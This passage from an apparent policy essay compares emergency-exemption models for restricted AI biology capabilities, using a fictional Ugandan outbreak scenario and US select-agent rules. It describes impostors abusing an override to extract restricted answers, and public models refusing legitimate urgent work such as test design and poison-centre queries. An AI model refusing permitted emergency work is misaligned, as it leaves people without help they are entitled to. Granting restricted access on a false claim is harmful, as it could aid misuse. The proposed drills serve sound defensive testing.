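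The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins* (2010), an earlier version of the public health rule, required applicants to submit a form showing why an emergency exemption was needed, and promised a written decision. Neither requirement appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), after a revision in October 2012. Without the form, the Secretary can act faster, but laboratories have less guidance on how to apply. The rule sets no deadline for the decision, although the same section gives the Secretary 14 days to decide on exemptions for experimental products.

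There is little public sign that anyone uses the emergency exemption. In a 2020 estimate of paperwork, CDC expected one exemption request a year, compared with 1,181 reports from laboratories that had identified a select agent. Even that request may not have involved an emergency, because the Federal Select Agent Program's current request form, *APHIS/CDC Form 5*, is for experimental products. The rule may be rarely needed, or too little known or too slow to be useful. In 2015, when the rule was about a decade old, the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* still recommended developing a way to speed up approvals or relax the requirements in urgent situations. The committee had gathered comments from 118 scientists, administrators and other interested people, so at least some of them probably found the existing arrangements inadequate.

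Rengarajan and Moore (2024), in *H5 Avian Influenza Virus Exemption*, report that on 6 June 2024 the US Department of Agriculture exempted H5 bird flu viruses from its select agent rules for three years. The department used its power to grant exemptions for good cause, which is separate from its emergency power. These exemptions can last at most three years at a time, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exemptions*. Because this one covered a whole group of viruses, each laboratory didn't have to prove that it was responding to an emergency.

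Diagnostic laboratories rely on an automatic exemption, which seems to work without anyone making a decision at night. A laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register as long as it keeps the material secure and reports what it found. It must report the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, immediately. For most agents, it then has seven days to destroy the material or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

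An automatic exemption makes sense here because the laboratory already has the pathogen, and refusing permission wouldn't remove it. But an AI developer's refusal does keep the answer from the user. The part of the exemption worth copying is its conditions, which the laboratory knows in advance and can meet without waiting for an official.

Copying the Secretary's exemption also faces a legal obstacle. Restrictions on AI models are mostly company policies, apart from occasional government measures such as the export controls of June 2026. A government can't exempt a laboratory from a company's terms by suspending a regulation. It could certify that an emergency is real, but developers would have to agree beforehand to act on the certificate.

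### An unknown illness on a Friday night

Suppose a hospital in Uganda calls Grace Auma, the fictional founder of a small diagnostics company, at nine on a Friday night. Six patients are severely ill, and the usual tests are negative. Auma has a public AI account, but no AI developer has vetted her company. She can immediately alert the health ministry and use a public model to organise the case reports. By midnight she has a partial genome of what looks like an unfamiliar virus, and the public model refuses to help her design a test for it.

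If the developer offers only clearance in advance, Auma has to apply like anybody else. If its reviewers work in San Francisco and start at nine on Monday, they will open her application almost three days after the hospital called, and may then hesitate over a company with so few credentials. Her quickest option is to contact the government institute where she used to work, if it already has clearance. Her former colleagues know her and can begin as soon as someone is at a computer. Someone inventing an outbreak would find this route difficult, because the institute would ask for samples and call the hospital.

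With an override, Auma declares an emergency, names the hospital and gets access within a minute. The system alerts a reviewer on night duty, who calls the hospital and the ministry. If the emergency is real, Auma has lost almost no time. If an impostor is using her account and the reviewer needs 45 minutes to find out, the impostor can ask a question every three minutes and get 15 answers, all logged under Auma's name.

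The developer can reduce this risk by holding back the restricted abilities until one independent person, such as the ministry's duty officer, confirms the outbreak. Auma might then wait an hour instead of a minute. That delay is reasonable for work that will last weeks, because it stops a false claim before the model gives its first answer. A crew treating a poisoned patient couldn't wait that long, which is another reason to have the public model give it the answers it needs.

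A temporary legal exemption would depend on officials. The US select agent rule covers laboratories that handle pathogens, not users of AI, but developers could agree to honour a similar exemption certified by a national health ministry. The ministry would have to investigate, find someone with the authority to sign and send the certificate to the developer. This could take hours if the country had practised, or days otherwise. An individual impostor would probably fail, but a government running a weapons programme could certify a false emergency for its own scientists. The developer might therefore also want confirmation from the WHO, which would add further delay.

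| | Clearance in advance | Override with later review | Temporary legal exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for Auma | About three days or more, unless a cleared institute helps | A minute, or about an hour with outside confirmation | Hours to days |
| Who decides | The developer's reviewers | Auma at first, then the reviewer on duty | A health ministry, then the developer |
| What the log contains | Her application, the decision and later use | Her stated reason, every request and the review | The certificate, its end date and every request |
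| A false claim | Likely to fail if reviewers contact the hospital | Succeeds until someone checks | Likely to fail unless the government takes part |

If the certificate lasted 30 days and was extended once, Auma's access would end after 60 days, 40 days short of the 100 that CEPI hopes a new vaccine will take. A time limit prevents an emergency power from becoming permanent, but the developer would need to process her ordinary application within those 60 days so that her work didn't stop halfway.

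### How to test an emergency route

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes an emergency route in its published biology access programmes. OpenAI's biodefence pages list no urgent application process, promised response time or telephone number for an outbreak. Developers may have private arrangements with governments, but those wouldn't help Auma unless someone in her government knew about them and could be reached on a Friday night.

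A developer could test an emergency access route before an outbreak. In its June 2026 plan, OpenAI proposes testing AI tools in preparedness exercises and tabletop scenarios, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis, with clear measures of whether readiness improves. These exercises could include getting access to the tools. A few should take place at night without warning, since a weekday afternoon exercise won't show whether anyone is on duty at night.

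In such a drill, real laboratories that the developer hasn't vetted would report an invented outbreak, and testers posing as laboratories would make false claims. Reviewers wouldn't know which cases were drills, and successful applicants would get a harmless stand-in for the restricted abilities. The developer could then measure how long honest teams waited, how many impostors got in and how many answers they received before anyone stopped them. It should also check later that the access ended on time and that someone reviewed the log, because that is where the Australian system failed.

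The number of false claims has to be fairly large. If 20 testers made false claims, reviewers who admit 14% of impostors would still reject all of them in about one in 20 such drills (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer would need about 59 false claims, all rejected, to be similarly confident that reviewers admit fewer than 5% of impostors. It could spread these claims over a year, which would also show whether reviewers became less careful as the drills became familiar.

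A simpler measure would be to test how well the public model serves poison centres. Toxicologists could write a set of urgent questions, including vague and badly typed ones, and ask them every month from an ordinary account. They would record refusals, fallbacks, wrong answers and how long it took to get usable advice. These tests could reveal a change in the model's safeguards before an emergency crew discovered it during a chemical spill.
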